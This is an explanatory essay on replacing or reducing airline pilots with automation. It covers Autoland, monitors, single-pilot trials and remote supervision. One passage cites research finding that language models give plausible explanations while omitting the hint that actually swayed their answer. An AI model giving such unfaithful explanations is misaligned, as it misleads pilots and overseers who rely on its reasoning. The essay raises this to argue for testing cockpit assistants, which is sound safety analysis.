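| Working with another pilot | The pilot's actions, workload and health | How the pilot sees the situation | When to question, help or take over | Prototypes and simulations |
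| Deciding that a procedure no longer fits | Whether each step has the expected effect | What each step is for | When to stop, and what to try instead | Almost nothing, except for cases that engineers prepared in advance |

Engineers could program such a machine by writing explicit rules, training it on pilots' behaviour, or giving it a model of a complete flight that it uses to plan its own actions. Alves and colleagues expect the first two methods to be brittle when something unforeseen happens. They note that software can learn emergency procedures from examples, but only the ones it has seen.

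### Faults and instruments

A steady drop in airspeed can mean that ice is building up on the wings. The drop that should cause concern varies by aircraft type, and a pilot who knows the type may react long before any alarm. Much of the other evidence never appears on an instrument. In some propeller aircraft, carburettor ice makes the engine slow down and run roughly and noisily. A machine would need microphones and vibration sensors to detect the same signs, and a way to combine them.

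Software does better when the evidence is numerical. On Air France Flight 447, the measured airspeed fell from about 275 knots to 60 within seconds. Actually losing that much speed in five seconds would require a deceleration of more than 2 g. A computer can reject the reading at once by comparing it with the measured acceleration.

The system then still needs a usable airspeed. Alves and colleagues suggest combining the last good air data with the current ground speed. But ground speed includes the wind, so a 30-knot error in the assumed wind becomes a 30-knot error in the airspeed, and an airliner's range of safe speeds is narrow at cruising altitude. On Flight 447, the crew had to handle this harder part of the problem.

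A machine crew member might also disagree with the pilot for a reason neither can detect. It would probably read sensors directly through the aircraft's data network, while the pilot reads a display that may be receiving different values, so both could be reasoning correctly from the data they have.

### Lowering the landing gear

To see how much lies behind a simple action, Alves and colleagues analysed the decision to lower the landing gear. They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

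- The controller does not give it when safety requires it.
- The controller gives it when it creates a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

If the machine does not lower the gear before touchdown, the analysis works backwards through possible causes. The machine may have learned to lower the gear only under certain conditions, and a failed sensor may make it appear that those conditions are not met. This could happen because nobody tested the sensor properly, or because the training never included its failure. The machine then does what it learned to do, and the aircraft lands on its belly. If a pilot notices the omission in time, the only consequence is a second approach.

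The pilot's presence also creates a new problem, because a pilot who suspects the sensor may move the gear lever by hand, and a machine that relies on the sensor could command the opposite. Alves and colleagues want the machine to question the pilot before doing so, but also to overrule a pilot who is incapacitated or intends harm. The machine would therefore have to determine why the pilot moved the lever.

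They offer the example as an illustration, and they acknowledge that STPA depends heavily on the skill and judgement of the analyst.

### Choosing an airport

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a system for small aircraft, takes over several of these functions at once. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start automatically. It levels the wings or climbs away from terrain while it picks an airport based on factors such as runway size, wind and rain. Then it flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, flight testing began in 2014 and Garmin obtained the first certification in 2020. Crosswind landings were especially difficult to automate because pilots correct for the wind intuitively, and engineers had trouble turning that into software.

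The FAA accepted a lower standard of reliability for this system than it requires for automatic landing in airliners, which makes sense for a last resort. If a flight would almost certainly crash without a pilot, a system that works 99 times in 100 saves nearly everyone, but that failure rate would be intolerable if every flight depended on the system.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator as saying that the two pilots put on oxygen masks and that the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose an airport near Denver, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and landed the aircraft, although neither pilot was incapacitated.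 The operator said the pilots had deliberately left the system on because the situation was complex.

Autoland flew the aircraft successfully but wrongly treated the crew as incapacitated, because it could not distinguish pilots who had passed out from pilots who were wearing oxygen masks and watching. The assumption is sensible, since a crew without oxygen can lose consciousness quickly. A 1999 Learjet crash that killed six people in those circumstances had inspired the system.

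The pilots were also supervising Autoland, which Garmin had designed to work unsupervised. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, and the flight manual supplement did not state this limitation. A recording by a pilot flying nearby suggests that the crew could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the system. The manual restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation.

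Most information about the event comes from the operator and Garmin, although the FAA said it was investigating. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft was built in 1984 and had the system installed only ten months before the event, so the system can be fitted to older aircraft. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* cites Garmin's figure of about 1,700 equipped aircraft. One success in a real emergency is almost no evidence of reliability, and the main evidence for the system is still its certification tests.

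Choosing an airport is also usually easier for Autoland than for an airline crew, because Autoland only has to land soon at a suitable one. A crew with a sick passenger and a minor aircraft fault may have to choose between a nearby airport with poor weather and a distant one with a good hospital. Nobody has shown that a machine can make such choices well across the range of situations that airlines encounter.

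### Talking and disagreeing

In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while dealing with a landing gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the fuel, but the captain did not act in time, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Accidents like this led airlines to adopt crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information, divide the work and challenge each other's mistakes.

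A machine could calculate the remaining fuel every second without becoming absorbed in the landing gear problem. But the crew of Flight 173 already had the fuel figure and needed somebody to make the captain act on it.

Alves and colleagues think this is why explaining a recommendation will not be enough. Research on explainable artificial intelligence usually assumes a neutral listener, but a pilot in trouble may already be committed to a wrong idea. They cite Air India Flight 855, also in 1978, whose captain rolled a Boeing 747 into the sea after his attitude display failed, despite his colleagues' attempts to correct him. They suggest that the main reason for having two pilots may be to provide second opinions.

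Their requirements for the speed brakes, panels that help an aircraft slow down or descend, show how hard it is to specify the way a machine should disagree with a pilot. In one version, the machine blocks the pilot's command to extend them if conditions are unsuitable. In another, it warns that the speed is too high and asks the pilot to confirm. Blocking the command protects against a confused pilot, but it would be dangerous if the machine's speed reading were wrong.

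According to Alves and colleagues, no design can both stop a malicious crew and let the crew always overrule the system when it fails. To stop the crew, the system must be able to overrule them. Involving someone on the ground does not remove the conflict, because whoever decides whether the crew is malicious or the system has failed has the final authority. Pilots can cancel Emergency Autoland, so it leaves that authority with them and offers no protection against a pilot who wants to crash.

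Large language models have made it much easier to build systems that converse with pilots. In *Virtual Co-Pilot* (2024), Fan Li and colleagues tested a model that combined a pilot's instructions with cockpit instrument readings and looked up the relevant procedure. It assessed the situation correctly about nine times in ten and found the right procedural information slightly less often. That is promising for a preliminary study, but an airliner's alerting system already uses fixed rules to bring up the checklist for many faults. A language model would be most useful where those rules do not apply, but wrong answers are also hardest to spot in those cases.

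A cockpit assistant's explanations need separate testing. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models could give plausible reasons for an answer while leaving out the hint that had swayed it. A pilot who hears such reasons may become more confident in a bad recommendation. Language models in 2026 are much more capable, but an assistant would still need tests with pilots whose initial judgment is wrong, including tests in which the assistant is also wrong.

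### From a robot arm to aircraft with nobody aboard

The Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), a DARPA programme, set out to build a removable kit that could do part of a crew's work in existing aircraft. One version, by Aurora Flight Sciences, used a robot arm in the co-pilot's seat. The arm could work the ordinary switches and levers, so the aircraft needed little modification.

Alves and colleagues examined a video of the arm and judged it too slow to be useful. A faster arm would have enough energy to injure the pilot or break the controls. They also noticed part of the arm pushing against the control yoke for four seconds, presumably unintentionally, during another task. A push like that can disconnect an autopilot, and accidental bumps have contributed to the loss of at least two airliners.

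Another branch of ALIAS connected software directly to the flight controls. In February 2022, Sikorsky, the developer, and DARPA, its sponsor, flew a Black Hawk helicopter for 30 minutes with nobody aboard, including manoeuvres around simulated buildings. They planned and reported the test themselves. It showed that the software could fly the helicopter and avoid obstacles, but did not measure how well it would handle a fault its designers had not expected.

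Automated cargo aircraft are at a similar stage. In 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody aboard, under a remote pilot's supervision. The company told The Air Current that its system would operate from taxi to landing, at first with a pilot in the cockpit, and that it is designed to meet or exceed the safety requirements for small aeroplanes. The company's statement of this design target is not independent evidence that the system meets it. Even with no crew aboard, a remote pilot would remain responsible for the flight, so much of the judgement would move to the ground.

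### When no procedure fits

An autopilot that disconnects when something fails would leave nobody flying the aircraft if the only pilot aboard were fighting a cockpit fire. Alves and colleagues therefore argue that a machine crew member must "never give up" and must keep doing something useful even when nobody can certify that its actions are safe.

They propose relaxed certification rules for such situations, but warn that manufacturers might use the exemption to avoid hard problems they should solve, and that the machine might enter this mode when nothing serious was wrong. Their first example is Flight 447, where a machine could have offered to hold a constant pitch and engine power while the pilots investigated. This was already the recommended procedure for human pilots, so it would have required persistence but no new solution.

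The other example required more of the crew. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people aboard, broke apart at 37,000 feet. Fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, and the control surfaces stopped responding. The crew had no procedure for this because the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered it too unlikely to need one.

When the aircraft began a descending turn to the right, the captain reduced power on the left engine, and the wings came level. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes how the crew kept using engine power to control the aircraft. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger offered to help, and the captain sent him back to look at the wings. The instructor reported that the control surfaces were not moving. The captain then gave him the throttles, which he worked with both hands because the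 damaged aircraft kept turning right and needed different power on each side.

They reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure, lined up with a closed runway. In the last 20 seconds the aircraft flew at about 215 knots and descended at 1,620 feet per minute. The right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up. More than 180 people survived. Albright, who writes about accidents for pilots, calls the crew's performance a textbook example of CRM.

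#### What a computer could do with the same engines

More power on one side swings the nose toward the other, and the resulting sideslip makes the aircraft roll. Burcham, Maine and colleagues measured this on an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, in *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (1996). A thrust difference of 20,000 pounds rolled the aircraft at only 1.5 degrees per second, after the engines took about a second to respond.

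Controlling height is harder. With the control surfaces fixed, extra power makes the aircraft climb instead of settling at a higher speed. It also sets off a slow oscillation, the phugoid, in which the aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed. A standard approximation gives its period as

T = √2 πV/g

where V is the speed and g is gravity. At 215 knots, or 111 metres per second, T is about 50 seconds. If the aircraft swings 30 metres above and below its intended path, its rate of descent varies by 3.8 metres per second, or about 740 feet per minute, either way. Whether it lands gently therefore depends partly on where it is in the cycle when it reaches the runway. To damp the swing, the pilot must change the power well ahead of the motion, while using the same two levers to keep the wings level.

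Burcham and colleagues found that pilots working the throttles by hand could keep rough control of every aircraft tested, but that a safe runway landing was "exceedingly difficult". The NTSB had concluded from simulator trials that training could not teach airline crews to do it reliably. (It is not impossible. In 2003 the crew of a cargo Airbus A300 landed at Baghdad on engine power alone after a missile hit the wing.)

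NASA then let a computer move the throttles. The pilot set the desired flight path and direction with the autopilot's knobs, and the computer compared these settings with the aircraft's motion and adjusted each engine. The MD-11 needed only new software in its existing computers. After a first landing in August 1995, the aircraft made two more without using its normal flight controls, including hands-off landings guided by the runway's radio beams. Burcham, Burken and Maine had already reported in *Flight Testing a Propulsion-Controlled Aircraft Emergency Flight Control System* (1994) that a similar system recovered an F-15 from an upset.

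NASA both developed and tested the system, but Kolano reports that pilots from airlines, the FAA and the NTSB also tried it. NASA later tested a cheaper version that needed no changes to the engine computers, and pilots made about 50 landings with it in a 747 simulator. No airliner in service is known to carry either version.

The computer flew by thrust better than people could, but people had already decided to use the engines in place of the control surfaces. According to Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files*, the NASA system began as a sketch the engineer Bill Burcham made on a napkin. The software didn't have to detect that the hydraulics had failed, look for another means of control, or recruit a passenger.

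### Monitoring the machine and the pilot together

Because such a machine might do almost anything in an emergency, Alves and colleagues want a separate monitor to watch the whole flight, an approach they call pervasive monitoring. The monitor would compare the aircraft's condition and surroundings with a model of safe flight drawn from regulations and pilots' handbooks. It would watch the human pilot as well as the machine, rather than supervising only one controller.

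The rules could be simpler than those the machine uses to fly. Deciding when to raise the landing gear may take complicated logic, but the monitor could simply require the gear to be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in emergencies. Alves and colleagues express the remaining risk per hour roughly as

risk = C₁Fm + C₂a

F is the rate of dangerous errors by pilot and machine together, m is the chance that the monitor misses one, and a is the rate of false alarms. C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a missed error and a false alarm. If replacing one pilot raised F tenfold, a monitor that missed one error in ten would bring the first term back to its old value. They suggest one in ten as the target for m, though they admit the number is a guess, and they allow about one false alarm in 10,000 hours.

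This works only if the monitor performs as well when the crew fails as it does in general. The crew is likely to fail in unusual situations, where the model of safe flight is also weakest. If the monitor missed half of these failures, the risk from missed errors would be five times the old value.

The words "except in emergencies" have to cover cases like Flight 232. Under another sample rule from Alves and colleagues, an approach is unstable if the aircraft descends faster than 1,000 feet per minute, and the crew should then go around, which means abandoning the landing and trying again. The DC-10 was descending at 1,620 feet per minute, so a monitor with that rule would have signalled a go-around in an aircraft the crew could barely control. Alves and colleagues let human pilots override such alarms. With no human pilot aboard, the machine needs another way to detect that the rule is no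 longer useful.

### One function at a time, or all together?

History gives some support to the view that machines will eventually take over each of these functions. Automatic throttles and anti-skid brakes already do jobs that pilots used to do, and Morris and Young treat this shift as a continuing trend. Digital engine controls now regulate fuel and power more consistently than a person could. Anna Dietrich, a consultant quoted by The Air Current, argues that automating every task within a function, as these controls do, is generally safer because it leaves less room for miscommunication between people and machines.

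Thrust-only control strengthens this argument. In the two decades before the MD-11 tests, pilots of at least five large aircraft types had to steer with their engines, and most crashed. Once engineers had solved the problem, they could in principle have used software to add the solution to every suitable airliner. A machine does not need to invent solutions in flight if people on the ground learn from each emergency and update it. Morris and Young accept that almost all the operational risk would then move to the designers, who would have to find the problems first.

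The opposing argument is that the functions depend on each other, so machines that can perform each one separately may not be able to perform them together. Autoland chose an airport and landed well but wrongly reported the state of the crew. On Flight 232, the decision to steer with the engines depended on a diagnosis, which the crew confirmed by looking out of the windows. To carry out that decision, they had to divide the work.

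Malfunctions that designers haven't prepared for could also matter a great deal, even if they are rare. According to the earlier figures, malfunctions occur on about one flight in five, and accidents on about 1.6 per million flights. If a machine perfectly handled the 99.9% of malfunctions its designers had prepared for, 200 of the 200,000 malfunctions in a million flights would remain. If only 1% of those ended in an accident, there would be two accidents per million flights, which is more than today's rate even if the machine prevented every accident that happens now.

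If coverage were 99.99%, the same calculation would give 0.2 accidents per million flights, and the machine could be much safer than present crews. These percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often airline crews meet a malfunction that no prepared response fits.

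## What happens to safety when pilots are removed?

Removing pilots can mean three changes. An airline can fly with one pilot awake, or one aboard, instead of two, move the last pilot to a ground station, or let aircraft fly for long periods with nobody watching. Each change removes different parts of the pilot's role in limiting automation, so evidence that one is safe is only weak evidence that the others are.

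| Step | What disappears | What moves, and where | New hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot instead of two | A colleague's check on the pilot who is flying | Cross-checks move to software or back to the same pilot; health checks move to sensors or cabin crew | A lone pilot who is ill or asleep, and a colleague who has only just woken |
| A remote supervisor | Hands on the controls, and direct sight, sound and smell | Modes, targets and diversions move to the ground; second-by-second flying moves to software | Delay, a lost link, jamming, several aircraft needing help at once |
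| No continuous supervision | Noticing faults that the software does not flag | Limits move to the operator and manufacturer, who set them before the flight | Long gaps before anyone notices, and the same fault in every aircraft |

### One pilot awake instead of two

Very long flights now carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which two pilots are aboard and one flies alone during part of the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and its partners to study whether these flights could be as safe as flights with today's two-pilot crews, and published the results in June 2025.

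Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance allows a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. An eMCO segment would last up to 150 minutes, with the resting pilot outside the cockpit.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the main simulator tests. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone until something went wrong. The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar. To imitate sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, they were not supposed to act or join in decisions for 15 minutes after the call to return.

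#### The sick passenger

On a simulated flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew called the lone pilot four times about a passenger who felt dizzy, fell unconscious, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile Lisbon, the obvious airport for a diversion, closed because of crosswinds. Of the nine pilots tested, four asked the captain to return after the first or second call. The other five waited until the fourth call, when a diversion was unavoidable.

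Most of the lone pilots did not find this hard, and their median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10. But one decided to divert to Lisbon after overlooking the notice that it was closed, and he discovered the mistake only when he went through the decision with the captain. A second pilot in the cockpit might have caught it earlier, but two people can also miss such a notice. In another crew, a captain who had returned early also chose Lisbon at first.

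#### Two hydraulic failures

The other flight was flying from Munich to San Francisco. Ten minutes after the captain left, one hydraulic system overheated. The lone pilot worked through the checklist and called the captain. As the captain sat down, a second hydraulic system began to lose fluid.

All nine pilots carried out the checklist actions correctly. Their median rating for mental demand was 7.9 until the captain resumed duty and 6.8 afterwards. The ratings varied widely, and two pilots gave the first period a 10 while two gave it a 0. Pilots credited the autopilot, which kept working, and the A350's clear status displays. Several said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

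One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed because a second warning sounded. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. The results ruled out every nearby airport and led the crews to London, about an hour further away, although the aircraft was displaying a message to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether these crews had left out reverse thrust as a precaution or forgotten it.

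In eight of the 18 runs across the two scenarios, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. The crew later changed that choice in four of those eight runs.

Captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 runs, often by starting on the landing calculations. Pilots called the rule artificial, especially when the person sitting idle was the one responsible for the flight. A rule that crews ignore this often is a weak safeguard against sleep inertia. The captains' help also means that the workload ratings probably understate what a pilot would face if the captain had obeyed. (On the other hand, these captains had not been asleep, so they had less reason to hold back.)

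The returning captains rated their awareness of the situation higher than the lone pilots rated theirs, with medians of about 47 and 33 in the hydraulic scenario. The displays may have brought the captains up to date quickly, or the captains may not have known what they had missed.

The biggest limitation is that no crew flew either scenario with both pilots in the cockpit throughout. The tests show ways a lone pilot can get into difficulty, but they cannot measure how much a second pilot would have helped.

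### When the lone pilot falls ill or asleep

Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) combines these tests with a separate experiment in an A320 simulator, in which 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot. Several pilots reported being bored and believed they had briefly nodded off. So an arrangement that gives one pilot more rest may make the other sleepier.

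The A320 crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and that people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform. The A320 crews also found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

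Sudden illness is much rarer than fatigue, but airline safety depends heavily on having a second pilot when it happens. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, mention the "1% rule" that aviation doctors use to set limits on medical risk. The rule accepts a risk of sudden incapacitation of about 1% a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is roughly one event per million hours. The usual reasoning is that only about a tenth of flying time is critical, near takeoff and landing, and that the second pilot fails to save the aircraft in one in a hundred of those cases:

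1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

This matches the limit for catastrophic system failures. With only one pilot and no automatic landing, incapacitation is dangerous in every phase of flight, so the two smaller factors no longer apply and the rate rises to one in a million. Software would have to save the aircraft in 999 of every 1,000 cases to bring the rate back to one in a billion. The task is easier in eMCO, because the software only has to detect the problem, wake the other pilot and keep the aircraft steady.

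American accident records from 1980 to 1989 list 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, they list 32 incapacitations, all with a single pilot, and 32 deaths. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot, since a lone pilot who fainted briefly and then landed safely might not appear in accident records. The single-pilot aircraft also lacked the automatic landing systems that some small aircraft now have.

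Partial incapacitation seems to be far more common. In a survey for the EASA study, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and many of these cases were probably tiredness. It also missed cases that nobody noticed.

A colleague in the next seat detects incapacitation reasonably well. In a 1971 simulation, crews took 30 seconds to 4 minutes, and 1.5 minutes on average, to notice that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may prevent this. Software can check for illogical commands, but a pilot in cruise may give no commands for long periods. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that measures every kind of incapacitation.

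Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but the average delay would then be 7.5 minutes, five times as long as the colleague's. They might also miss subtle confusion, and many cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

Some emergencies leave no time to wake a colleague properly. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Toilet breaks are also a problem. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go on average only a little more than two hours between toilet visits. If the lone pilot cannot wait, nobody alert is at the controls.

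### What "not demonstrated" means

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not mean that eMCO is less safe. For example, one of nine lone pilots chose a closed airport, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1 in 350 to almost 1 in 2 (95% confidence interval). If two-pilot crews made the same mistake once in 20 attempts, nine runs could not show whether lone pilots do better, worse or equally well.

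The distinction makes little difference for approval, because whoever wants the change has to prove it is safe. It matters more for research, because further development would be hard to justify if tests had shown that lone pilots were less safe even in the best possible cockpit. The EASA study did not test such a cockpit, because manufacturers had shared few details of the systems they intend to add.

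Still, the study gives grounds for concern beyond a lack of data. Two pilots checking each other catch some errors that one checking alone would miss. Rutten and colleagues found that software could take over some predictable checks, but they found no way to replace them all. If nothing replaces the others, more errors will get through unless some other benefit makes up for it. Better rest might, but the study could not determine whether pilots would be better rested overall.

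#### How others read it

The international federations of airline pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) go further than EASA. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, their August 2025 paper for the assembly of the United Nations' aviation agency, cites the study's conclusion and calls the risks "beyond tolerable levels". The study did not measure the risks, so it does not establish that they are intolerable.

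Some of the federations' other arguments do not depend on it. New pilots learn by flying with experienced ones, and eMCO would reduce the hours they fly together. The federations also consider eMCO an attempt to cut labour costs, not to solve a safety problem. The outcome could affect both their members' jobs and the manufacturers' sales.

Pilots in the A350 tests were also concerned that if airlines used eMCO to fly longer routes with two pilots, waking a colleague early might mean the crew could not legally reach the destination. A lone pilot would then have a strong reason to delay asking for help. Rutten and colleagues assumed that duty limits would stay as they are, and therefore expected extra costs and little economic benefit.

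Manufacturers argue that existing automation can support one pilot during long periods of cruise. Airbus's aims, set out in a 2022 presentation, include detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, limiting the effects of errors and allowing safe toilet breaks. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations the project consulted, along with bodies representing pilots and airlines. Airbus's aims address many of the study's objections, but the researchers could not judge whether the systems would achieve them.

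In *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, Gilbert described the outcome as a pause. EASA's plan postpones flights with fewer pilots but continues work on the technology. The agency wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload, and to use it first with two pilots. Airlines could then collect data on how often the system misses a drowsy pilot while a second pilot is there to notice, but they would learn less about how a pilot behaves when alone.

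### One pilot for the whole flight

Pilots already fly some small business jets alone, such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the Pilatus PC-24. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for these aircraft, partly because they carry fewer people, so the jets' safety record does not show that an airliner could meet airline standards with one pilot.

If the only pilot of an airliner collapses during takeoff, the aircraft must detect the collapse almost at once and either abandon the takeoff or complete it, choose an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that such an aircraft must in practice be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would then work in the conditions in which people monitor worst, mostly watching a machine that can do the whole job but having to make sudden decisions when something unforeseen happens.

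A trained flight attendant could act as a reserve pilot, but would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. A ground operator could also replace the second pilot. If each flight had its own ground operator throughout, the airline would still pay two people, and communication between them would be more complicated. The economic case therefore depends on one ground operator covering several flights.

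### A supervisor on the ground

If the last pilot also moves to the ground, the supervisor can still choose targets, restrict what the automation does and select an airport. But the supervisor cannot smell smoke, feel a vibration or, as the captain of United Flight 232 did, send someone to look at the wings. The supervisor can compare two instruments only if the aircraft sends both readings and the link delivers them.

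The delay in the link between the aircraft and the ground makes it hard to steer by hand. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit travels about 72,000 kilometres between the two, which takes 0.24 seconds. The supervisor's command takes as long to return, so the link adds almost half a second even before any processing. If this raises the total delay in the crossover model described earlier from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, the loop with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, which had a phase margin of 38 degrees, becomes unstable. To restore that margin, the person would have to correct errors only about three-eighths as strongly. Ground radio and satellites in lower orbits have much shorter delays.

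Designers usually avoid this problem by letting software stabilise the aircraft while the supervisor changes its height, heading or route. This keeps the supervisor out of the fast control loop in which pilot-induced oscillation occurs. But if the stabilising software goes wrong, as on Qantas Flight 72, the supervisor may have no faster or simpler control to counter it.

The link can also fail completely, so a remotely supervised aircraft needs a plan it can carry out alone, such as circling and then returning to base. Suppose an aircraft needs the supervisor's help once in 1,000 hours and the link is down for a thousandth of the time. If the two events are independent, the aircraft needs help and cannot get it about once in a million hours. But if one in ten of the faults that require help also cuts the link, the aircraft is left without help about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as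 often.

Such a combination occurred near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006, with a Predator B drone that US Customs and Border Protection was using to patrol the border. The pilot's workstation froze, so he transferred control to a second one, which had been operating the camera. The lever that had adjusted the camera now controlled the fuel, and it was in the position that cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The aircraft then shut down some of its equipment, including the satellite link, to save battery power. It crashed without hurting anyone. The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for changing workstations.

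The pilot could hardly have made this error in an ordinary cockpit, where the fuel lever does not also control a camera. Remote control removed the danger to the crew, but it also created a new way to stop the engine and a new way to lose contact.

An attacker can also interfere with the link or with satellite navigation. Rutten and colleagues cite recent cases of jamming, which blocks a signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. A pilot aboard can often continue by looking outside or using other navigation aids, but a remote supervisor may see the same false position that the aircraft's computer is using.

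### One supervisor, several aircraft

The National Research Council distinguishes two ways of supervising an aircraft without watching it continuously. With periodic supervision, the operator checks each aircraft at set intervals, such as every 15 minutes. With event-based supervision, the system alerts the operator when it detects a problem. Designers can combine the two.

Periodic checks can reveal faults that the software has missed, but the checks may come late. If someone checks every 15 minutes, the next check comes an average of 7.5 minutes after a fault occurs. An airliner at 450 knots covers about 56 nautical miles in that time. Frequent checks also limit how many aircraft one person can handle. If understanding an aircraft's situation takes two minutes, one person can check at most seven aircraft every 15 minutes, with almost no time left for anything else.

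Event-based supervision allows faster responses and lets one person cover more aircraft, but it relies on the software to detect when a person needs to step in. The supervisor must then work out what is happening after perhaps hours without involvement, a problem the National Research Council considered important to research.

Suppose each aircraft needs its supervisor's help once every 20 hours, for 12 minutes, which is 1% of the time. A supervisor of ten aircraft is then busy only about a tenth of the time, but when one aircraft needs help, there is roughly a 9% chance that the supervisor is already helping another. With 20 aircraft, the chance is about 17%.

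These figures hold only if the calls are independent. If a storm closes the destination of all ten aircraft at once and each again needs 12 minutes, the last one waits 108 minutes. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many aircraft one person can safely supervise. An operator could keep extra staff in reserve, but that would reduce the savings, and the reserves would be even less up to date on the flights.

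If an adaptive controller's gain drifts in calm air, both kinds of supervision could miss it, just as a software monitor of height and speed could. Detecting the drift would require monitoring the gain itself and knowing which values are dangerous.

### Flights that nobody watches continuously

Most experience with such flights comes from small drones. The National Research Council suggested basing supervision on the mission, the vehicle and its surroundings. By those criteria, small drones are the easiest case because nobody is aboard, they can often fly over empty land, and some can descend by parachute if they fail.

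By its own count, Zipline, an American company that delivers medical supplies and other goods, has flown more than 100 million autonomous miles without a serious injury. At 60 miles per hour, that is about 1.7 million hours, enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate of serious injuries is below two per million hours. This is an impressive record for delivery drones, but it cannot show that a similar system would meet the one-in-a-billion limit for an airliner.

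Projects to carry passengers are at a much earlier stage. In October 2023, China's aviation regulator certified the design of EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot aboard. Staff in a control centre supervise its short flights. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an uncrewed air taxi in the United States and plans to have one person on the ground supervise several aircraft. The Chinese certificate means that a regulator accepted one design for limited use, but it will take many more flights to learn how often supervisors have to step in and how often they do so in time.

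#### Who is responsible under Part 108

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, to allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Such flights had mostly required individual waivers. The proposal covers uses such as deliveries, surveys and farming, generally below 400 feet. It does not cover passenger flights.

Under the current rules for small drones, a licensed remote pilot is in command of each flight. The proposal would give the main responsibility to the company. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who would oversee flights and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's licence. The manufacturer would declare that its design met standards the FAA had accepted. A final rule could divide these duties differently.

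Under this arrangement, the manufacturer and the company set most of the limits before the flight, deciding where the drone may go and what it does if something fails. That is sensible if the drone can always land safely by itself. The arrangement also avoids blaming a coordinator for failing to prevent something no one could have prevented in the time available. But a company can be legally responsible for a flight in which no one can intervene, so the rule does not replace the pilot's ability to cope when a limit turns out to be wrong.

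### One fault in every aircraft

Removing pilots would prevent accidents that begin with fatigue, distraction or a misread display. But copies of the same software make the same error in the same conditions, while human errors vary between crews.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each meet the same rare situation. If each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mishandling it, independently of the others, about one aircraft is lost. Now suppose the same software flies all of them, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a flaw that makes it fail in that situation. The expected loss is still one aircraft, but now there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that none are lost and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them are.

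In practice, people would usually ground the fleet after the first accident. If the situation that caused it arises in one aircraft at a time, software may do better than pilots, because engineers can correct every copy, while thousands of pilots have to learn the lesson separately. But people may not ground the fleet in time. The 737 MAX fleet kept flying after its first crash, and the same software contributed to a second crash less than five months later.

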